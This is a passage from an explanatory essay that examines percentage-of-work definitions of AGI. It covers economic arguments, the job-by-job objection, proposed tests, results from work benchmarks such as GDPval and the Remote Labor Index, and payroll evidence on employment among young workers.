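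When AI's share of work is measured in dollars, AI seems less important as its work gets cheaper, even if nobody invents any new work. In the example, AI can do $2,320 of the $3,300 worth of work that people do each hour. Suppose it takes over that $2,320 of work, the price falls by 90 percent, and customers buy the same quantity as before. The automated work is now worth $232 and the work that people still do is worth $980, so AI's share drops from 70 percent to 19 percent. If the price falls by 99 percent instead, AI's share is about 2 percent.

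Customers would probably buy more at the lower price, but no one knows how much more. If they bought three times as much, AI's part would be 42 percent. It would stay at 70 percent only if they bought ten times as much. Khosla has given conflicting answers about medicine. In his full essay, he considers it likely that total spending on US doctors will stay the same while patients receive ten times the services. In the summary, he says a 90 percent fall in medical costs is unlikely to raise consumption tenfold, because people won't break more bones when orthopedic care gets cheaper. He is more consistent about accounting, where he doubts that demand would grow nearly tenfold.

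Khosla told Fortune that labor accounts for $15 trillion of US GDP and that this "will mostly go away". He meant that the work would become very cheap, so AI companies would not collect anything like $15 trillion for doing it. AI could therefore do most of the work people do today and still make up a modest part of the future economy.

### A fixed list or a changing one

One obvious way to repair the threshold is to use a fixed list of the work people do on a chosen date, weighted as it was then. The other is to use a changing list of the work that exists after the economy has adjusted to AI.

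Fixed lists are common in forecasting. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about "all tasks that humans are currently paid to do". The median answer was that AI could already feasibly automate 21.5 percent of them. Respondents gave even odds that it could automate 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50. Aguilera Briones describes a newer threshold from forecasting and risk research. To meet it, AI must be able to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it.

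Testers can write down a fixed list of tasks and check a machine against it, and falling prices don't affect the score. But a fixed list still has the combustion engine problem. Farming once employed more than half of England's workers, and machines now do most of what they did. Judged by a list from that period, machines met the charter's threshold of "most" long ago. Similarly, if ordinary software gradually took over 80 percent of the tasks on a 2025 list over the next fifty years, while people moved into other work, AI would pass the threshold without anyone noticing. People in 2075 would see machines failing at most of the jobs they knew and would find it strange to call them AGI.

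A changing list avoids this, because AI has to do most of what people at the time consider work. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that the jobs of the future will be radically different and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, an old list of jobs will become less and less informative.

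But if the list of work changes with the economy and each task is weighted by its economic value, successful automation can look trivial. Someone in 1800 who could look up farm machinery's share of the modern economy would find it tiny, like that of top hats, and might conclude that neither invention deserved much attention. Yet farm machinery freed most of the population from growing food. AI could look just as unimportant by this measure if it did all office work for almost nothing while plumbers and nurses remained scarce.

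No one can use a changing list of human work to measure what a new system can do on the day it is released, either. That would require knowing how far prices will fall, how much more customers will buy, and which jobs people will invent, all of which depend on deployment.

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. A shopping basket from 1950 contains things nobody buys now, but today's basket can't show how prices have changed since 1950 for the people who lived then, so they update the basket regularly and link the results. Testers could do the same with work, asking each year how much of the previous year's paid work AI could do at the previous year's wages. An AI that had mastered only the jobs of 2025 would score lower as work changed, unless it could learn new jobs.

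A recent fixed list seems the better choice for a capability threshold, since people can at least agree on whether a machine has passed. But the list becomes less useful as it ages. If AI can do 80 percent of 2025's work by 2030, most people will still have the jobs on the list, so the result will roughly measure how much of current work AI can do. If that takes until 2075, the list will be too old for the result to be a good measure of this.

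### Why the last 20 percent can matter most

Under either list, the formula treats every hour or dollar of the remaining work as equal. Restrepo provides a reason not to. In his model, people and computers can both supply each kind of work. The quantity of a given kind is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing devoted to that work, and α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human labor. If α is infinite, no amount of computing can do the work. Restrepo's AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, including physical work, so his definition corresponds to a threshold of 100 percent.

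Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning output can't keep expanding unless the supply of this work also expands or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in supply while the rest of the economy keeps growing, without its price rising excessively. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support, and judicial work as examples. Restrepo calls the examples illustrative, and some are debatable. Businesses depend on courts to enforce contracts, for instance, so a permanent shortage of judges might hold back growth.

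In an extreme case of a bottleneck, every product requires all kinds of work in fixed proportions. Suppose also that AI does its part instantly and for free, and that people can retrain for whatever is left. If AI can do a share S of the hours, the same workforce can produce at most 1 / (1 − S) times as much as before. That is 2.7 times as much at 63 percent, 5 times at 80 percent, 10 times at 90 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent, while at 100 percent human labor no longer limits output. Going from 80 to 90 percent adds more output than going from 0 to 80 percent.

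If people can't retrain, the limit is much lower. In the example, AI does only 20 percent of the tradespeople's work, so 20 tradespeople can now do what used to take 25. Output can rise by at most a quarter, even though AI does 70 percent of the work measured by wages.

Real economies are more flexible than this. Builders can use prefabricated walls when there aren't enough bricklayers, and customers can switch to products that need less human work. If the remaining work is supplementary, the limit may not exist. Two economies that have each automated 80 percent of their work could therefore develop very differently if people in one still repair the power lines while people in the other wait tables.

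The weights can't show this difference in advance because they come from wages before automation. Restrepo expects that workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn large temporary pay premiums if the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more computing power. In the example, if the price of the care and trade work that people still do doubles after the automated work has become 90 percent cheaper, AI's share of total value falls from 19 percent to 12 percent. The premium disappears when AI can do the last task that uses those workers' skills, and their wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace them.

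In the long run of Restrepo's model, machines can do all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work that machines could do, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Computing's share of GDP approaches 100 percent because its quantity grows without limit while its price settles above zero. His AGI would therefore eventually pass a test based on a changing list as well. These results assume competitive markets and ever-growing computing power, but his distinction between the two kinds of work doesn't depend on how the long run turns out. An AI that can do 80 percent of human work could make an economy five times as productive or many times more than that, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Restrepo discloses that he has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

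## Whether work can be automated without general intelligence

Either one versatile system or thousands of unrelated programs could do 80 percent of human work. Marcus objected to the 80 percent definition of AGI on these grounds. He asked readers to imagine "replacing every single job one job at a time", with a separate specialized system for each, and wrote that this would be impressive but not general.

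### The job-by-job argument

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. For every job, someone could build a specialized system that does that job and nothing else.
2. If all those systems existed, AI could do at least 80 percent of human work.
3. A collection of systems that can each do only one job has no general intelligence.

AI could therefore pass the threshold without any AGI existing. Marcus's argument only requires that the specialized systems be possible, because a single counterexample can refute a definition, however unusual it is. For example, a plucked chicken refuted the ancient definition of a human as a featherless biped.

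Requiring a single system, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did, does not clearly avoid the problem, because "a single system" is a loose idea in computing. In his lecture to students, Nilsson quoted Alan Turing's remark that a universal machine removes the need for "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs". Any laptop is such a machine, so a company could put a thousand job programs on one behind a single login screen without making them any more general.

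A better test is whether a system can do a job that nobody has written a program for. The first requirement for an AGI on Adams and colleagues' list is that it can take on new tasks without reprogramming. Its structure may change, even drastically, but the system has to make the changes itself. Marcus's collection fails this requirement when a new kind of job appears, so his argument holds as a matter of logic.

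### Definitions that accept many programs

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, explicitly allowed AGI to be a collection of programs. In 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its forecasts about AI. To explain what it meant by AGI, its announcement described a world where, for any job a person can do, "there is a computer program (not necessarily the same one every time)" that does it for $25 an hour or less. In that world, programs could also manage companies.

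That sentence was only an illustration. The contest would count AGI as developed once AI caused a transformation as profound as the one in that imaginary world. AI could therefore qualify without replacing people in every job. A system that automated scientific progress would probably be enough. AI that caused human extinction would count automatically, even if it had never done paid work.

This makes sense for a funder worried about consequences, because many narrow programs could transform an economy as thoroughly as one general system. Todd sees the same advantage in the term "transformative AI", which covers systems that are amazing at research but can't do most other jobs. But it means the Future Fund was using "general" for something that need not be general.

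FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023 and changed the definition of AGI to AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. A thousand programs that each took years to write would not meet this definition. The change brought back some of Nilsson's idea of an educable system, but the new definition didn't specify whether human engineers would do the training.

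### Why narrow systems might not be enough

Defenders of an economic definition can accept Marcus's logic but argue that nobody will ever build the collection he describes. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who defines AGI by the share of jobs AI could do, makes a version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that no predefined set of skills can automate even one job, because people's tasks change from day to day and depend on things they learned at work.

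Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said she had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed why people are worth employing. The task depends on how that particular lab prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task will depend on something else. She can learn both without anyone building a training program for her.

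In a hypothetical case where the slide task takes ten minutes a week and the biologist costs $30 an hour, automating it saves $260 a year. A custom classifier that costs $50,000 would take about 190 years to pay for itself. A thousand labs with exactly the same task could share the classifier and recover the cost in ten weeks, but each lab prepares its slides differently.

Even a job that sounds narrow can require broad abilities. Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeping cleaner on Nilsson's list of jobs would have to do everything in the coffee test and more, so a system built for that job would need to cope with houses it had never seen. Jobs also change. A payroll program that is correct in December may be wrong in January because the tax rules have changed, and someone has to update it.

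In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) suggests that the best way to automate a wide range of tasks may be to build systems that learn new tasks from very little data, because most useful tasks may not have much training data. If so, anyone who automates most jobs will probably have built a general system to do it.

### How narrow systems could still get there

The objection that work includes unforeseen tasks is much stronger against a threshold of 100 percent than against one of 80 percent. If routine tasks take up 85 percent of working hours, narrow programs could do those and leave the rest to people. AI would then pass an 80 percent threshold measured in hours. It would still fail the test in Patel's essay, which requires AI to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, because nearly every such job includes some unforeseen tasks.

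Employers can also change the work to suit the machine. Replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to build around what the models can do instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a human. Machines have often taken over work this way. A dishwasher doesn't scrub plates as a person does, so people buy dishwasher-safe plates. The biologists could likewise agree on one way of preparing slides and share a classifier.

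Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to perform better than general ones. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same limited capacity, an effect called negative transfer. They argue that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably not match a system specialized in protein structures unless it is internally divided into specialized parts. Some language models do something like this by using different subsets of their parameters for different queries.

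That exception weakens the argument as support for Marcus, because a model could contain specialists and still be general. Better quality also doesn't make a specialist affordable when the task is worth $260 a year.

### Who builds the next program

But narrow programs could become cheaper to build. If an AI could write the slide classifier for $50, the classifier would pay for itself in ten weeks in a single lab. Millions of narrow programs might then be practical. But an AI that could build a working program for any small task, in any lab or office, would itself be a strong candidate for general intelligence.

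*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea in detail. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large set of services, such as translating languages, proving theorems and designing aircraft, with no single agent that does everything. Some services would develop new ones. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a pool of coordinated services could have it even if each service were specialized.

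This challenges Marcus's third premise. If human engineers have to write a program for each new job, the general intelligence involved is theirs. But if the collection can write its own programs, it meets Adams and colleagues' requirement as a whole and seems to count as general. Marcus's argument therefore holds only for a collection that depends on people to extend it.

A reader who commented on Patel's essay imagined how AI might reach that point without learning as people do. Tens of thousands of copies of an AI would work for customers, notice which skills they lacked, and build training exercises to acquire them. The copies might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with so many collecting it at once, they could still learn a new job faster. The commenter admitted that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because the copies could not each gather data from a different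 war.

In late 2025, people were still organizing most of this work. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build exercises to teach AI models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the billions of dollars spent on experts' worked examples to the era of expert systems. This suggests that Marcus's scenario would more likely involve a single model with thousands of skills that developers trained separately. Such a model could do many jobs and still be poor at learning a new one.

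Patel thinks AI companies would not pay for all this training if they expected their models to be able to learn on the job soon. Their spending is weaker evidence than he suggests because, as he concedes, it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, during training, even if each copy could learn them for itself.

### How much a passing score would show

Marcus's claim is about logic, and Patel's is about what people can build in practice, so both can be right. Doing 80 percent of human work does not entail generality, but it could still be good evidence of it. How good depends on how easily a system without generality could pass too. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

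odds of generality after a pass = odds before × P(pass if general) / P(pass if not general)

An observer might start out thinking a system is equally likely to be general or not. If general systems pass a test 90 percent of the time and other systems pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is general from 50 to 90 percent. But if developers spend years training on exactly the occupations in the test, so that systems without generality pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 53 percent. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* makes the broader point that a good description becomes a bad one once people use it as a target.

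The speed of the change matters too. Farm machinery took over one operation at a time, as Marcus's collection would. But if a single new model suddenly became good at hundreds of occupations when its developers had prepared it for only a few, the job-by-job explanation would be hard to believe.

### General systems that do little paid work

A system could also be general yet do little paid work. Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. A bright ten-year-old can learn many subjects but can't yet do an accountant's job.

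In this section, a system is "economically substitutable" if employers could use it in place of people for most paid work, at a price they would accept. A system can be general, economically substitutable, both, or neither.

| | Economically substitutable | Not economically substitutable |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A system that learns any job as quickly and cheaply as a new employee | A system that learns just as well but costs $10,000 an hour |
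| **Not general** | Marcus's collection of job-specific programs | Deep Blue, which could only play chess |

Of the four cases, only Deep Blue is a real machine. Both properties come in degrees, so real systems can fall between these cases.

Cost is one of several things that could prevent a general system from being used for work, and whether each matters depends on the definition of AGI. The $10,000 system would exceed the Future Fund's limit of $25 an hour, but OpenAI's charter has no such limit. A law forbidding AI to sign prescriptions would matter only under definitions based on deployment.

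Lack of trust is harder to classify. A hospital might refuse to use an AI out of habit, which is not evidence of a flaw in the AI. But if the hospital refuses because the AI makes serious mistakes that nobody can predict, the AI lacks the reliability that Marcus's definition of AGI requires.

A system without a body would fail a test that included roofing and dishwashing, but it might soon be able to do such work through robots. Patel notes that people can do useful work by remotely operating existing robots after very little training. An AI that learned as well as a person could presumably do the same, so he regards robotics as mostly a problem of learning.

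Patel also doubts that a truly general AI would go unused while firms slowly adapted. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares such an AI to skilled immigrants, who manage to join an economy right away. Unlike them, an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also often can't tell which applicants are good, but an employer who had tested one copy of an AI would know what to expect from other copies.

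The comparison works less well where the law is the obstacle. Foreign-trained doctors, however able, often can't practice until they requalify. But legal barriers protect some occupations much more than others, and they would be unlikely to keep a cheap, reliable and general system out of most office work for decades.

People have overestimated how much work a broadly capable model could automate. Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. By the end of 2025 it had not done so, and he concluded that there was more to both intelligence and labor than he had realized. People who blame slow adoption would say that judgment was partly right about what the model could do.

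### The Turing-AGI Test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed a test meant to measure generality through work. He thinks it is reasonable to define AGI in cognitive terms, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. But he thinks the public expects AGI to do most or all knowledge work, and that companies promising AGI within a few quarters rely on a much lower standard.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes the Turing-AGI Test, in which the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, is given a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days. For example, the subject might train as a call-center operator, then take calls and receive feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

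Ng wanted to let judges ask anything, as in the original Turing test, but without the test's incentive to deceive. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, programs did better with the judges if they imitated human typing errors.

The judge's plan stays secret until the test begins, so developers can't build a program for that job. Marcus's collection would pass only if it already contained a suitable program or could produce one during the training period. Because of the training period, the test measures learning as well as existing skill, which brings it closer to Chollet's view of intelligence.

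Ng does not specify how many jobs an AI must be tested on, and passing on one would prove little. An AI that could handle 80 percent of the jobs judges might choose would pass a one-job test 80 percent of the time. Its chance of passing on ten independently chosen jobs would be only about 11 percent, while an AI that could handle 99 percent of the jobs would pass on all ten about 90 percent of the time. Testing ten jobs would take weeks, and judges would have to avoid obvious choices that developers could prepare for, such as call center work.

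*The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a post on a forum run by Ng's education company, argues that any human-designed test will use familiar software, language and procedures, all of which an AI may already have seen in training. The AI might then pass by recombining patterns it knows rather than by learning on the spot. This is a reasonable worry, but the human subjects also have years of experience using browsers and dealing with customers, and recombining what one knows may be a large part of how anyone learns a job. The objection would matter most for work unlike anything in the training data.

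The test leaves out manual work, and a few days are too short to show whether an AI keeps improving over months, as a good employee does. It also sets no limit on cost, so a system that costs $10,000 an hour could pass. The lack of a limit makes the test less useful for predicting effects on employment, but helps keep generality separate from price. Nobody appears to have run the test yet. Ng would be content if every AI failed, because he thinks this would reduce the hype and therefore the risk of an investment bubble.

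### Occupations that developers did not train for

A controlled experiment could provide better evidence about whether the ability to do human work is a good sign of general intelligence. Before a developer trains its next model, an independent group would choose 50 occupations at random. The developer would agree not to buy data or build training exercises for those occupations, but could train for all the others. Testers would then compare how much the new model improved over the old one in the 50 occupations with how much it improved in the rest.

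If performance in the 50 occupations rose nearly as much as in the rest, the model would be applying its skills to new work. If it stayed flat, the developer would be automating jobs one group at a time, much as Marcus imagined. The results would need careful interpretation because the model would already have been trained on internet text describing nearly every occupation. Overlap between jobs would also complicate the comparison, since training a model to be a paralegal will probably help it as a legal secretary.

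Testers could reduce these problems by inventing a workplace, with its own software and rules, and counting the hours of instruction that the AI and newly hired people each needed to reach an acceptable standard. They could also change the rules halfway through. A system would be doing what Adams and colleagues required if it adapted after reading a memo, without waiting for its developer to retrain it.

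An AI that could do 80 percent of current work but failed these tests would be a real example of what Marcus described. If developers repeatedly failed to get near 80 percent until their systems passed the tests, Patel's claim would look right, and the share of work a system could do would be a fair substitute for a direct test of generality. Outsiders can't run the experiment with the 50 occupations on their own, because they would need to know what the developer trained the model to do.

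## How AI performs on real work

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither argued that AI now outperformed people at most paid work. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether it does. Several groups give AI systems work that professionals have already done for money and compare the results, and economists look for the effects of AI in payroll records. What this evidence implies about OpenAI's charter definition depends on whether "most economically valuable work" means office tasks, whole projects, jobs, or everything people do for pay.

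### Office tasks judged by experts

OpenAI's own benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, is GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen because they earn the most in total within the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on things they had produced at work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

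Other experts in the same occupation judge the results. They see the request and rank two or more unlabeled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. They could sometimes guess the source because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An AI succeeds if its work ranks at least as high as the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in October 2025, succeeding in 47.6 percent of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 that December, and companies have released much stronger models since.

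Because ties count as successes, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 percent. For example, it would score 55 percent if experts called a tenth of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly. Opus 4.1 was therefore a little behind the professionals, and GPT-5.2 was probably ahead of them.

Neither score measures the share of work that AI can do. An accountant whose reports are worse than a colleague's 60 percent of the time can still do accounting. Conversely, an AI that wins 70 percent of comparisons could make ruinous mistakes in the other 30 percent.

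GDPval is most relevant if the charter's phrase means well-paid computer work, counted task by task. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a fifth of the $15 trillion that Khosla gives for all US labor. An AI that beat the professionals on every GDPval task would therefore still not do "most" work by value unless it did about as well in occupations that OpenAI didn't sample. Even within the 44 occupations, the benchmark leaves out some work, including tasks that require talking to people, using a company's private software, or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request also supplies the full context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it, the model they tested did worse.

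### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete projects. The researchers got most of them by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games, sound editing and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630.

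The AI gets the client's brief and input files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the experts who graded GDPval. This comparison makes the index look more reliable than it should, because evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

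The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2 percent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By late October, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, a difference of one project out of 240. The model that prompted the September announcements could therefore do about a fifth of these projects to the standard of a paying client.

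Some of the improvement came from giving the systems more resources. In 2025 each system had a budget of at most $30 per project. By July 2026 the usual budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized its drafts. A customer would presumably use the same aids, so the higher scores fairly describe what AI can do, but they overstate how much the models alone improved.

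The failures are often easy to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked low-effort. In another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

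A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it from different angles to catch that, which AI judges do badly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while the humans gave it 6.25 percent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but anyone relying on its absolute scores would have overestimated how much of this work AI could do by a factor of almost three.

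If the charter's phrase refers to complete pieces of remote work, the index shows that AI is well short of "most". But the sample covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and it could understate or overstate AI's ability. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which AI may do well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the study's web platform. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that requires interacting with the client or a team, which AI may do worse.

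### Work inside professional software

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether AI can use the specialized software of many industries. Its 1,490 tasks come from projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, chosen with the help of the US government's list of occupations, but leave out physical industries. The AI works on a virtual computer with the relevant programs installed. It might have to lay out a circuit board, map the structures in a brain scan, or move a running cheetah from one video into another.

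Scripts do nearly all the grading by comparing the AI's files with a hidden reference. On many tasks, the AI must meet a condition before it can score any points. For example, if its instructions for a milling machine would make the tool collide with something, it gets zero, no matter how accurate the finished part would have been. An AI passes a task only if it gets full marks.

In the June 2026 results, the best system passed 24 percent of the tasks but none in the hardest group. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results as of late November for a revised set of 122 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9 percent, followed by Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4 percent each and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6. The revised exam seems to be easier, since Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2 percent and Astra at 34.2 on the earlier tasks. Perhaps two-thirds of the apparent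 rise since June therefore reflects better AI.

With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4 percent, far above its pass rate. It usually did much of the work even when it failed. Partly finished work is more useful when its faults are easy to find. A nearly finished video may need ten minutes of editing, but a circuit board with one wrong connection could take an engineer all afternoon to debug.

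Scripted judging is cheap and consistent, but *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, points out that a script can only show whether work meets the requirements it tests. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. A client might therefore reject some of the work that passed Agents' Last Exam.

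Sun and colleagues write that an AI able to pass the exam would be ready for sustained work in the relevant profession. The public exam has about two tasks per field, which is too few to show this. For example, one of its two legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register, so passing both would not show that an AI is ready to practice law.

The exam is the broadest of the three benchmarks, so it fits a reading of the charter that covers all computer-based industries. A pass rate of 46 percent is close to "most" of the exam's tasks, but those tasks were not chosen in proportion to how often people do such work or how much they earn from it.

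### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month. The best AI system at release matched or beat professionals in 47.6 percent of comparisons on GDPval, while the best on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 percent of projects. The gap is wider for GPT-5.2, which scored 70.9 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

A project can fail because of one bad part. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and an AI has an 85 percent chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, it would complete the project 20 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance on each part, it would complete the project 82 percent of the time. This could explain why project scores were low at first and why they have risen fast.

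The added chance of failure with each hour of work can't fully explain why AI fails at projects. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates stayed level or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. A model that lacks one necessary ability can fail at a short project as easily as a long one. Some work that is quick for a skilled human, such as transcribing music, was still beyond the models, while they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

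Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the conflicting results to the content and context of the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval in terms of its writing, web searches and administrative work. Their own projects include far more design, video and 3D modeling, where an AI has to notice mistakes by looking at or listening to what it has made.

Benchmark builders decide how hard their tasks are, and they have a reason to choose difficult ones, since a benchmark that every model passes can't show which model is better. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks that Scale Labs runs, and 7.9 percent on MBABench 2.0, a set of spreadsheet tasks that Snorkel AI lists. Because scores depend on how hard the chosen tasks are, these results don't show what share of programming or finance AI can do, and none of these scores can serve as the share of work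 in an 80 percent threshold.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files before the AI gets a task, so the benchmarks don't test that part of the work.

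The test also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it has to work only from the written brief, while a freelancer can show the client a draft and ask for feedback. An AI might score higher if it could ask questions.

### Consistency on easy questions

*READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in businesses, observes that work benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent completes the work and how well. A company also needs to know whether it can rely on the agent. Opus 5.5's score of 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index could mean that it succeeds every time on a fifth of the projects, or that it has a one-in-five chance on each. The first kind of AI would be much more useful, because customers could learn which projects to give it.

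*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, though not on paid work. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8 percent. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4 percent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

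Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Many failures in the Remote Labor Index were also visual.

Small error rates add up over a working day. An assistant that takes 50 simple steps a day and gets each one right 97 percent of the time will get through about one day in five without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, that rises to 19 days in 20. Real error rates on simple steps are probably lower than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Employers have long experience of the mistakes people make and have built checks around them, but an AI that can draft a merger agreement and then miscount the signatures needs different checks.

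Inconsistency matters most for the words "highly autonomous" in the charter, because it makes constant supervision necessary.

### Use and employment

The Anthropic Economic Index measures deployment, which these tests do not, by sorting people's conversations with Claude according to the occupational task each one resembles. In its first edition, in February 2025, about 36 percent of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4 percent had it in at least three-quarters. Those figures are too old to describe current use. Newer data from the same method would still cover only one company's customers and could still misidentify the work being done, since a conversation about a lease may come from a tenant rather than a lawyer. Heavy use is some evidence that AI can do a task, because people seldom keep using a tool for work it can't do. Light use is much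 weaker evidence that it can't, because people may not have tried.

The most detailed employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses the payroll company ADP's records on millions of US workers. It found no evidence of widespread job displacement up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

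The 19 percent is how far employment among exposed young workers fell behind employment among less exposed ones, not how far it fell overall. If employment had grown from 100 to 105 in the less exposed group, it would have dropped from 100 to about 85 in the exposed group. A gap like this can easily go unnoticed in national totals. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8 percent of the workforce and a third of them were in exposed occupations, the shortfall would reduce total employment by only half a percent, and by less if some of the affected workers found other jobs.

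Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) considered the diagnosis flawed in an earlier version of the study, which had put the gap at 16 percent. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms that cut back often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people first. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites other research that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so it can't explain any decline that began earlier. But the gap has continued to widen since August 2025, which is harder to attribute to a shock in 2022.

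Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

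These small effects don't refute claims about what AI can do. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Firms may also use AI to produce more with the same staff. The ADP data end in June 2026, before OpenAI released Astra in September, so they can't confirm or refute anything Brockman or Huang said about it.

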